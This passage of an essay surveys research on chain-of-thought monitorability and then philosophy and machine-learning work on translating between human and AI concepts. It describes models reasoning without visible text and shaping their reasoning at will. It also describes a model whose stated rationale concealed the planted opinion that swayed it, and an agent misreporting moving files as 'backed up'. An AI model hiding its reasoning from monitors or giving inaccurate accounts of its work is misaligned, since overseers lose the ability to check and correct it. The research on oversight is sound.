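Two months after the release, OpenAI published a broader study of where the decline comes from. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models had written. It tracked two proxies for monitorability instead of measuring it directly. One was how much a model can do without a chain of thought. The other was controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase.

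A chain of thought is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer if the model can shape that text at will. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented low controllability as good news. By September, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

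The researchers found that the two proxies have partly different causes. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data can increase controllability. Better prediction of human text after pretraining (lower perplexity) and some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but still concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

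The link with perplexity may be the most important result. A plausible explanation is that human writing leaves out much of the thinking behind it. If a textbook sets an exercise and prints the answer on the next line, a model that predicts that line well has to work out the answer in a single pass. Developers have spent years trying to lower perplexity, and doing so is one of the main reasons models improve. Reasoning could therefore move out of the text even if every company refused to use neuralese.

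draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures, as OpenAI has done. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a digest written by an AI model, gives some of the post's estimates. An internal OpenAI model could do tasks of about 25 minutes with no visible reasoning, with a plausible range of 15 to 50 minutes, and the figure would reach an hour by 2027 if the trend held. The estimate is lower than AISI's 40 minutes for Astra, which suggests that such numbers depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

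The post is also relevant to the dispute about looping. When draganover fitted the trend to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. Astra looked normal in OpenAI's own analysis, but OpenAI had included Astra when it fitted the trend. Something other than perplexity therefore seems to have boosted the Astra models' ability to work without text. Recurrent depth is an obvious candidate, although the models probably differ from earlier ones in other ways too. However, OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's architecture did not cause the change in controllability.

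AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May. This is useful confirmation because AISI doesn't sell models and has no stake in whether OpenAI's measurements are right.

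### Does the text show the real reasoning?

All this matters less if the chain of thought never reflected what the network was doing. The network computes with activations, and the text need not describe them accurately. A chain of thought that does reflect the computation is called faithful, and some are plainly not. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra answered health questions that included a patient's opinion, planted to influence the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a sensible rationale that looked independent of it, so a reader would have missed part of the cause.

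The limit on depth provides a partial answer. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the network has to write intermediate results into the text for later passes to use, which makes the text part of the computation. For easier problems, the network can settle the answer in one pass and write a justification that plays no role in reaching it. Written reasoning should therefore be more reliably faithful on hard tasks, which are often the ones where an overseer most wants to know what the network is doing.

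This also shows why models' ability to work without text is a concern. If a model working without text can only do tasks that take a person up to 6 minutes, it probably has to write something useful to do a 20-minute task. If the limit is 40 minutes, writing is optional for the same task. Even when a model has to write, the depth argument guarantees only that the text makes sense to the model, which could still be using a private convention, as in Lewis's signalling game.

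An incomplete record of a model's reasoning can still be useful. In its 2025 study, OpenAI found that monitoring the chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, and its tests of Astra generally found the same. For instance, actions alone may show that a model did badly on a research task, but not whether it was trying to do well.

### A safeguard with an expiry date?

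Readable reasoning is a recent development. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that gave it confidence in scaling up reasoning models. Two years later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading companies and research groups, called models that think in human language a "unique opportunity" for safety. The paper, which Geoffrey Hinton and others endorsed, warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

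Others doubt that readable reasoning was ever going to last. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, gives a "very high" chance that within a year the chain of thought will no longer be able to do the job developers now use it for. Taylor and colleagues are less specific about timing in their May report, but they identify more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and regard readable reasoning as something today's systems happen to have.

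People who agree that the safeguard is temporary can still disagree about how much effort to spend preserving it. If it will fail anyway, developers might do better to work on a replacement. But the replacements, such as reading activations directly, are not yet mature enough, so a few more years of readable reasoning could be valuable. OpenAI is trying both to preserve readable reasoning and to develop replacements, and is also looking for training methods that encourage monitorability. In the system card, it promises not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card doesn't give the limit, so the promise is hard for outsiders to check.

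The same pressures apply to memory. Agents currently keep their notes and exchange messages in text, but Taylor and colleagues warn that future systems might store memories as lists of numbers or keep updating their weights between sessions. Someone trying to learn why such an agent had reached a different conclusion from last week's would have no notes to read.

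## Can very different minds understand each other in principle?

If agents start storing their memories as lists of numbers, people will need a way to translate them. Philosophers have long asked whether translation is always possible, but they have mostly considered remote tribes, animals and aliens. Their answers often conflict because they mean different things by understanding. For example, a person can know what a message refers to without sharing the experience behind it or being able to follow the reasoning that produced it.

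### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who has to learn a completely unfamiliar language without an interpreter, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai", so the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. The linguist then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations and notes whether people agree. This also takes some guesswork, because the linguist must first work out which word means yes.

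Suppose people say yes to "Gavagai?" exactly when they can see a rabbit. The word might still refer to a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage of a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't settle which, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

The linguist could point twice and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A rabbit lasts from one minute to the next, but a rabbit stage does not. However, the question needs a local expression for "is the same as", and the linguist has to guess which expression means that too. A rival linguist could translate "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" and the other expression as "belongs to the same animal as". Both linguists would then expect the same answers, because the rival's two unusual translations cancel out, much as the listener in Lewis's signalling game can undo the speaker's relabelling.

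Quine thought that linguists could extend this trick to a whole language, writing translation manuals that all fit everything the speakers would ever say, yet give incompatible translations of many sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his thesis that nothing objective in the world makes one translation the right one, which is a stronger claim than that the right translation is hard to find.

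Translators have the least room to disagree about remarks on things in plain view. They will all agree that someone who says "Gavagai" is reporting a rabbit in some form, but they have much more room to disagree about a theoretical sentence such as "Neutrinos lack mass". Similarly, an overseer can easily check an agent's message that a server is down, but not a message that a program's design is "brittle".

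Quine's indeterminacy of translation may do little harm in practice. If two translation manuals agree about everything a speaker would say or do in any situation, people who use them will make the same predictions. A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" when it means "healthy rabbit" has a more serious problem, because they will wrongly expect speakers to call a sick rabbit "gavagai". But that is an ordinary mistake that more evidence can correct.

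AI developers also have evidence that Quine's linguist lacked, because they can look inside the speaker. Quine didn't expect looking inside people to help, since two bilinguals could speak both languages the same way and still translate between them differently. A recent, more hopeful mathematical reply uses natural latents, which are hidden variables that explain what two parts of the world have in common. It gives conditions under which one mind's variables must translate into another's.

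### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Donald Davidson built on Quine's approach but drew a more reassuring conclusion. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argues that nobody can make sense of a wholly untranslatable language.

Davidson argues that we can't interpret other people without assuming that they are right about most things, a policy he calls charity. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted boats, and they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) Your friend may have misidentified the boat, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely, but you can conclude this only by assuming that your friend is right about most other things. An interpreter who knows nothing of a language can't begin without making the same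 assumption about nearly everything its speakers believe.

By the time we recognise some activity as language, we have already matched many of its sentences with our own beliefs. A wholly alien way of thinking would have to be largely true but untranslatable, and Davidson doubts that we can separate truth from translation. For example, we can say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, but only because we can translate it.

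Davidson considers the objection that we might be able to translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, but the differences could add up so that nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they seemed to tell us so, we might begin to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

This reply is weaker for digital minds, because engineers can test for communication without translating anything. Suppose two networks exchange activations while solving a problem together. If engineers scramble these messages and the networks do much worse, the messages probably carried information the networks needed. Davidson could refuse to call this a language, but it would still be communication that people couldn't follow.

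In a different objection, Thomas Nagel imagined a community of people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. A philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that nobody has thoughts the community couldn't understand, and would be wrong, because physicists understand general relativity. Our own inability to make sense of an untranslatable idea may be equally poor evidence that no such ideas exist.

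Even if Davidson's argument works, it rules out only a total failure of understanding, and the realistic danger is partial failure. Davidson accepts that translation can break down locally when we can translate most of what surrounds the breakdown. A person and an AI system could agree about thousands of everyday facts and still fail to share the one distinction that matters for a decision, just as the outsider with five categories for ten states cannot tell some of those states apart.

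Davidson denies that evidence can always separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. If an agent reports that it has "backed up" files that it actually moved, it may be wrong about what it did, or it may use "backed up" in its own way. An overseer would want to know which, because telling the agent where the files are would correct a false belief but wouldn't change how it uses the phrase.

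Charity can also mislead an overseer. It relies on knowing which sentences a speaker holds true, so a system that lies could spoil the interpretation from the start. And it favours sensible readings, which can be wrong, as with the agents' "cold read".

Today's language models share many beliefs with people because they learned from human writing. But a long series of self-modifications could gradually reduce this overlap, as in the chain from English to Plutonian.

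### Lions and bats

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. The remark is mainly about ways of life. Just before it, he describes a traveller who has mastered a foreign country's language but still can't understand its people.

If a lion said, "There is an antelope by the river," we would know what it was referring to and could go and look. We would have more trouble knowing why it mentioned the antelope or what it might do next. We wouldn't necessarily have to share the lion's life to learn this, since zoologists can predict a good deal of what lions do by watching them. With language models, this gap in our ability to predict is easier to overlook because they talk fluently about hunger and old age without having lived through either.

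Nagel argued in 1974 that however much we learn about a bat's brain and behaviour, we can't know what it is like for the bat to find its way by echoes. But we can work out what the bat learns from the echoes. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so an echo that returns after 12 milliseconds comes from something about two metres away. A zoologist can use this distance to predict where the bat will turn. If a digital mind has experiences, people may never know what those experiences are like, but they could still understand its messages about everything else.

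### What gives an AI's words their meaning?

An AI system's words might not refer to anything. Some sceptics call language models "autocomplete on steroids" and conclude that there is nothing to understand. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply that this inference is a fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also valuable. They argue that language models really understand questions and hold beliefs. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), their defence of AI cognition is neutral on consciousness, so it doesn't depend on solving Nagel's problem.

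In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) ask what could give an AI's output its meaning. One of their examples is SmartCredit, a system that gives a loan applicant a score of 550. Something has to make that score a claim about the applicant's credit rather than just a number.

Cappelen and Dever look for an answer in externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In a standard example, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still ask a question about elms, because the word connects the speaker to experts and, through them, to the trees. Similarly, SmartCredit's score could get its meaning from the loan records in its training data and from how lenders use it. They also argue that existing theories of meaning are too centred on humans. For example, a theory that requires a speaker to have human-like intentions might rule out from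 the start that SmartCredit's score means anything.

Externalism makes shared reference easier, since two minds can refer to the same thing even if they work very differently inside. It helps less with prediction, since someone can ask about elms without being able to pick one out in a park.

*Making AI Intelligible* builds on the premise that AI outputs seem to mean what the same words would mean from a person, according to a review in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. Local terms such as "clean null" show that this appearance can mislead. What a word refers to can also change over time without anyone intending it. Philosophers' usual example is "Madagascar", which named part of the African mainland before European travellers mistakenly applied it to the island.

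### Are some ideas beyond people?

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that every kind of mind has limits. A monkey will never grasp what an electron is, because its mind can't form the concept. McGinn calls this cognitive closure and suspects that people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. If McGinn is right about people, AI systems might form other concepts that people can't grasp. This is hard to test, because a problem that nobody has solved may simply be difficult.

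Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI systems will make some decisions they can't explain accurately, and that people won't be able to understand some of the accurate explanations that do exist. He adapts to superintelligence Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk, although the obstacle here is complexity rather than a different way of life.

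In one of Yampolskiy's examples, a neural network uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant to approve or reject the application. If the explanation includes every fact and every weight, nobody will find it useful. If it includes only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

Yampolskiy supports this with a theorem about compression. There are 2ᴺ different strings of N bits, but the number of shorter strings is only

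1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ − 1.

No method can shorten every string without losing information, and fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. If an explanation is a compressed version of a decision and the model behind it, some decisions will have no short explanation.

The mathematics is correct, but it gives little indication of how common such decisions are. Most strings are random, whereas neural networks work because the world has patterns. The argument also requires an explanation to be 100% accurate. If two facts about an applicant predicted 97 out of 100 decisions, a loan officer who knew this would understand a good deal about the system. A short explanation can even be exactly true if it answers a narrow question. "The system would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts were half as large" leaves out nearly all the weights, but it may be what the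 applicant needs to know.

Two of Yampolskiy's other arguments are less convincing. In one, he suggests that people can't understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against each other and doesn't measure how difficult an idea is. In the other, he uses Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given system. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. However, a computer reaches each decision in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps is a complete account of how it got there, though the record may be far too long to read.

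### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no explanation is permanently beyond people, so no mind could be beyond our understanding in the way that ours is beyond a monkey's. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another computer can. People can also follow a program step by step, using pencil and paper as extra memory. If an AI's thinking is a computation, then people differ from it only in speed and memory, and they can extend both with technology. Deutsch calls people universal explainers because he thinks they can also keep creating new explanations.

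A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone patient enough could work through a Go program's arithmetic by hand and choose brilliant moves without learning anything about Go. Deutsch's point about creating explanations is stronger, because people have repeatedly invented concepts that none of their ancestors had. This record shows that people can greatly extend what they understand, but not that they can do so without limit.

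### A proof too long to read

Even if Deutsch is right, time and memory can be severe limits. A proof with a trillion steps, each simple enough to check in one second, would take a person nearly 48,000 years to check at 16 hours a day. The proof is comprehensible in principle because each step is simple, but nobody will ever comprehend it by reading it.

A thousand readers could share the work and finish in about 48 years, but each would see only a thousandth of the proof. A computer could check it all much faster, and people would then know that the theorem is true without knowing why. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about neural networks. In principle, engineers could convert one into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

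Sometimes a new idea makes a long argument unnecessary. The first n odd numbers always add up to n squared, so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A machine could check every case up to a trillion, and nobody could read the output. But anyone can see why the rule holds by arranging dots in a square. To turn a 3-by-3 square into a 4-by-4 one, you add three dots along one side, three along another and one in the corner. That makes seven, the next odd number, and each larger square takes the next odd number in the same way.

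In practice, therefore, Deutsch and Yampolskiy disagree largely about how often such shortcuts exist and how quickly people can find them. People also have limited time to understand a self-modifying system, because it keeps changing. AIDE² adopted a rewrite about every 27 hours, and at that rate an explanation that takes a month to absorb would be about 26 versions out of date.

### Concepts without words

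According to the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, some processes are computationally irreducible, which means that the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. He argues that even these processes contain regularities that let someone skip steps, and that concepts pick out such regularities. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram estimates that human languages have about 30,000 common words, while a neural network can easily form millions of internal groupings that resemble concepts, most of which have no name. Image generators can produce pictures from what he calls "interconcept space", the regions between familiar things where people could have concepts but don't.

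People may fail to understand an AI system for two reasons. The process they are trying to understand may have no shortcut, in which case even a more capable mind can't explain it briefly. Or the system may have found a shortcut that people haven't, which they may be able to learn.

Wolfram is unsure how much people could learn from a larger mind. It could probably give us a rough version of its ideas, but we might understand as little as a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and catches only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". But in decades of designing a programming language, he has seen ideas that once seemed obscure become familiar through teaching. People usually have to master one level of abstraction before they can start on the next. Some ideas remain very hard. Combinators, a way to build any computation from a few abstract operations, still baffle most people after more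 than a century.

In *How Should We Talk to AIs?*, Wolfram (2015) predicted that AI systems that started out talking in English would have to keep extending it as they discovered new distinctions. He proposed that they use his own Wolfram Language instead, because people can read it and a word in it can include its definition or a set of examples. He admits that he may favor this solution because it is the tool he already has. His prediction looks fairly good after the Emergence experiments, although the names that spread fastest there were for tools and proposals, not for categories beyond human understanding.

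### What would count as evidence?

Nobody has produced two complete translation manuals of the kind Quine described, partly because it would mean translating an entire language twice from scratch. With an AI system, researchers could try this by training two translators separately and checking that both predict the system's behaviour equally well in new situations. If the translators regularly disagreed about what the system's messages refer to, overseers would have to take indeterminacy seriously. Agreement would be reassuring, but less so if the translators had similar designs and so were likely to make the same choices.

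Davidson's position would be hard to defend if networks exchanged messages that clearly carried information on many subjects, but every attempt to translate them failed. It would gain support if translators could always start from many shared beliefs, even with systems that had never learned from human writing.

For externalism, the useful evidence is what happens when circumstances change. Suppose SmartCredit's scores had always matched both applicants' reliability and their postcodes, but then postcodes stopped matching reliability. If the scores still tracked reliability, lenders would have good reason to read 550 as a claim about credit. If they tracked postcodes instead, lenders might have misread them all along, or the scores might be false claims about credit. The scores alone might not show which explanation is right, as with Davidson's yawl.

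McGinn and Deutsch disagree about what would happen if people tried to learn a concept that a machine had found first. If people are closed to the concept, they should eventually stop improving, even with more time, better teaching and written notes. If Deutsch is right, they should keep improving, however slowly. Researchers have begun to run experiments on this, but a failure after a few weeks wouldn't show whether people are closed to the concept or just slow to learn it. Success would show only that people aren't closed to that concept. Researchers could use the same experiments to test Wolfram's idea by giving people a name and examples for one of a network's unnamed groupings, then seeing whether they can use it to make better predictions.

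Researchers could test how much Yampolskiy's argument matters in practice by giving people explanations of different lengths and measuring how well they predict a system's next decisions. If one page were enough to predict 99% of the decisions, and the remaining mistakes were minor, the impossibility of a perfect explanation would matter little. If people did no better than chance until the explanation was nearly as long as the model, Yampolskiy would be right in practice as well as in theory.

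## Do minds that learn the same world form the same concepts?

Minds learn most of their concepts, so two minds that learn from the same world may end up with similar ones. If an animal is a dog, it probably barks, eats meat and has four legs. Any mind that has to predict what animals do can therefore save effort by grouping dogs together, whatever it calls them. The general idea, which AI researchers call natural abstraction, is that the world's structure makes some concepts much more useful than others, so a wide range of capable learners should arrive at roughly the same ones.

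The way children learn words gives the idea some support. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. A few sightings of a dog can't rule out every other meaning of "dog", such as Quine's suggestions of parts of the animal or brief stages of its life, so a child must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. However, children also share a brain design with their parents, which could explain why they form the same concepts. Neural networks allow a better test, because researchers can vary the design, the training data and even the sense through which a network learns.

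### How to compare two networks

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They regard a photograph and its caption as two views of the same world, so they expect a network trained only on images and one trained only on text to represent that world in more similar ways as both improve. The name refers to Plato, who thought the things we perceive are shadows of an ideal reality.

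A network's representation of an input is the list of activations it computes, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers can compare two networks by looking at which inputs each one places close together. They can't compare the coordinates directly, because nothing makes the seventh number in one network correspond to the seventh in another.

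Huh and colleagues did this with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each item, their measure finds the ten nearest images in the vision network's space and the ten nearest captions in the language network's space. If three of the ten belong to the same items, the score is 0.3. For n items and k neighbours, the average is

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k,

where Nᴬ(i) and Nᴮ(i) are the sets of k items that the two networks place nearest to item i. Language models that were better at predicting text had a higher overlap with vision models.

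Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one task well, larger networks are more likely to find one of those ways, and training tends to favour simple solutions. If they are right, a system that keeps improving itself should move towards the same representations as other capable systems.

### Agreement by chance

Global measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items, not just near neighbours. The best known, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also seemed to show convergence. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher scores even when they have nothing in common.

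One cause is a network's width, the number d of activations in each list. An ideal measure would give zero for two networks whose activations were independent random noise, but the expected CKA score is about d/n when d is small compared with n, the number of items. With 1,024 items, noise of width 256 scores about 0.2 and noise of width 4,096 scores about 0.8. Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline, which doesn't depend on width. With k = 10 neighbours, each of an item's neighbours in one network has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among its ten in the other, so the expected score is k/(n − 1), or just under 0.01.

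Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network give 768 comparisons, and the best of these will look fairly good by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that the pairing with the images is random, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. The score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero:

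calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

A raw score below the threshold counts as zero. For example, if the raw score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the calibrated score is 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were near each other, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. It holds that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, which is a weaker claim than that they converge on a shared overall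 map.

### What exactly converges?

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA is global and depends on how similar items are, not just on which ones are neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences with a global measure that ignores distances. They found the minimum spanning tree in each network's space, the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, and counted the links the two trees shared. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration.

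You et al. then gave less credit for a shared neighbour if the networks disagreed about its distance. When a 10% disagreement removed about 60% of the credit, the average score fell to 39% of its original value. When a 1% disagreement removed that much, it fell to about 6%. The results for the trees were nearly the same. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

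Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the trees add much. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one.

Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. In one family of language models, calibrating the best match across layers turned a positive trend in CKA (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they chose the layers in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend. That family had only three model sizes, so the figures are rough, but the result held in three other families. It is therefore still unclear whether networks are converging globally.

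Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify this. If researchers may apply any linear transformation before comparing two networks, the test can become trivial. When a network has at least as many activations as there are items, some transformation will usually map its points exactly onto the other network's, even if both sets are noise. If researchers may only rotate and shift the points, hardly any two networks will match. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have not reached a consensus on what the networks would be converging to.

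Agreement about which things are most alike already helps communication. Two people who both think wolves are more like dogs than like cats can teach each other words by pointing at examples. But they may still disagree about whether a particular wolf-dog cross is enough like a dog to count as one.

### Broad categories and fine detail

Comparing ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items is also a coarse test, because in such a small collection a car's nearest neighbours may be the only other vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

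With more items to choose from, the vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make. Both choices are sensible but different. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours (150,000 out of 15 million), the overlap hardly changed as the collection grew. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this difference in scale, which is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that what the models share is coarse.

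Captions leave out much of what is in a picture, which could explain the gap. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) criticises the Platonic argument for assuming that each sense records events in the world one-to-one. Longer captions did improve agreement in Koepke and colleagues' tests, but agreement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the level between two vision models. The models seem to organise the same details differently. Koepke and colleagues compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, such as the tick's world of warmth or the bat's world of echoes.

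Koepke and colleagues also found that, on the Wikipedia data, more capable language models no longer matched vision models better than less capable ones did, at least when capability was measured with reasoning and knowledge tests. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) recovered the trend by using careful captions written by people. Overlap then correlated with scores on a general knowledge test (0.66), but not significantly with scores on maths problems. On the better captions, overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These tests again used about a thousand items, so they provide little evidence about fine detail.

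Brain scans allow a more direct comparison with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies, most of which tested how well a model's activations predict a person's brain activity when both receive the same story or pictures. Overall, models and brains partly matched, and larger models often matched better. But in one study, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed once the researchers corrected for the number of activations, much like the width problem in CKA. In another, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brains nearly as well as models trained on billions. Models may therefore not keep getting closer to people as they become more capable.

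It is also hard to tell whether networks are converging because they learn about the same world or because they learn from the same human data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations don't establish a single underlying reality, since the similarity may be partly spurious. Shared mistakes need not prevent communication, since two people who both think whales are fish can still talk about whales. But if networks are similar because of human data, the similarity could fade in future systems that learn mainly from their own experiments.

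### Translating without a dictionary

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that learn to predict what will happen next in simulated environments, such as a maze. Each network received its visual input from a different, already trained vision network. Those that used modern vision networks mostly became more alike as they learned, but one that used an older design, ResNet, did not. It was usually worse at planning, which might explain the difference, but in the maze it planned about as well as some of the others and still represented the environment differently. Learning about the same world may therefore not be enough for learners to represent it similarly if their designs are too different.

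Li and colleagues also used model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter. If the combined network still works, the early layers must contain the information the later ones need, in a form the adapter can convert. Several combinations planned nearly as well as the original networks, which shows that an adapter can translate one network's information into a form the other can use. However, two networks can be stitched together successfully without organising their information in the same way.

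An adapter usually needs matching examples to learn from. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that doesn't need them. It translates embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines and similar software use to represent the meaning of a text. To learn a translation, vec2vec trained on a million embeddings from each of two models, with no text in common between the two sets.

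Vec2vec converts both kinds of embedding to and from a shared intermediate form. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that the second network classifies as genuine. Vec2vec also learns to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other kind and back, and to keep the embeddings of similar texts close together.

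Jha and colleagues then compared each translated embedding with the correct one and 8,191 others. The correct one was closest in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models. In six of the twenty combinations, untranslated embeddings did about as well because the models were already so compatible. In the other fourteen, untranslated embeddings almost never matched.

Embeddings can be matched this way because they form clusters of different sizes at different distances. The signals in the lantern example have no such structure, so an outsider has no way to prefer one code over its reverse. Matching embeddings is similar to matching two unlabelled maps of a city by turning one until the streets line up. If the streets formed a perfectly regular grid, several positions would fit equally well, and you would have to guess.

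The success of vec2vec suggests that Quine's worry about rival translations may not matter much for these models. But Jha and colleagues expect such translation to work only for networks with the same training objective and kind of data, and all the models they used had learned from human text. Accuracy was much less reliable on medical records, which differ from the questions and Wikipedia passages used in training. It ranged from 1% for one pair of models to 100% for another. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

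The output of vec2vec is also a list of numbers, which people can't interpret directly. Jha and colleagues partly solved this problem by translating embeddings from an unknown model into a familiar model's embeddings, then using existing tools to recover information such as the topic of an email. A familiar network can thus help people understand an unfamiliar one, if the two are similar enough.

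### When translation is guaranteed

Such experiments show that translation sometimes works, and Wentworth and Lorell prove conditions under which it must. They imagine two minds, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate pockets of gas in a sealed container. Each model includes a latent variable, a hidden quantity that explains what the mind observes. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that someone who knows Λᴮ can work out Λᴬ, whatever latent Bob uses.

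The theorem assumes that the two models agree on the observables, meaning they give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Bob can disagree with Alice about everything else.

It also assumes mediation, which means that each latent explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once you know the latent, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

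Given these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy means that she could work out its value from either observable alone:

Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent. You can measure the whole container's temperature from either pocket of gas, so temperature is redundant. Once you know the temperature, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one pocket barely helps you predict those in the other, so temperature also mediates.

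These conditions are sufficient because X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λᴮ is known, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must be independent too. Both equal Λᴬ, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has no uncertainty left, so Λᴮ must determine Λᴬ. For instance, if Bob describes the gas by the average energy of its molecules, Alice can work out the temperature from that.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ as his latent. This is allowed because X₁ provides no further information about X₂ once you know X₁. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so she must be able to work out Λᴬ from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so she must be able to work out Λᴬ from X₂ alone too.

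If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other. Alice and Bob then have the same concept, even if they use different words for it.

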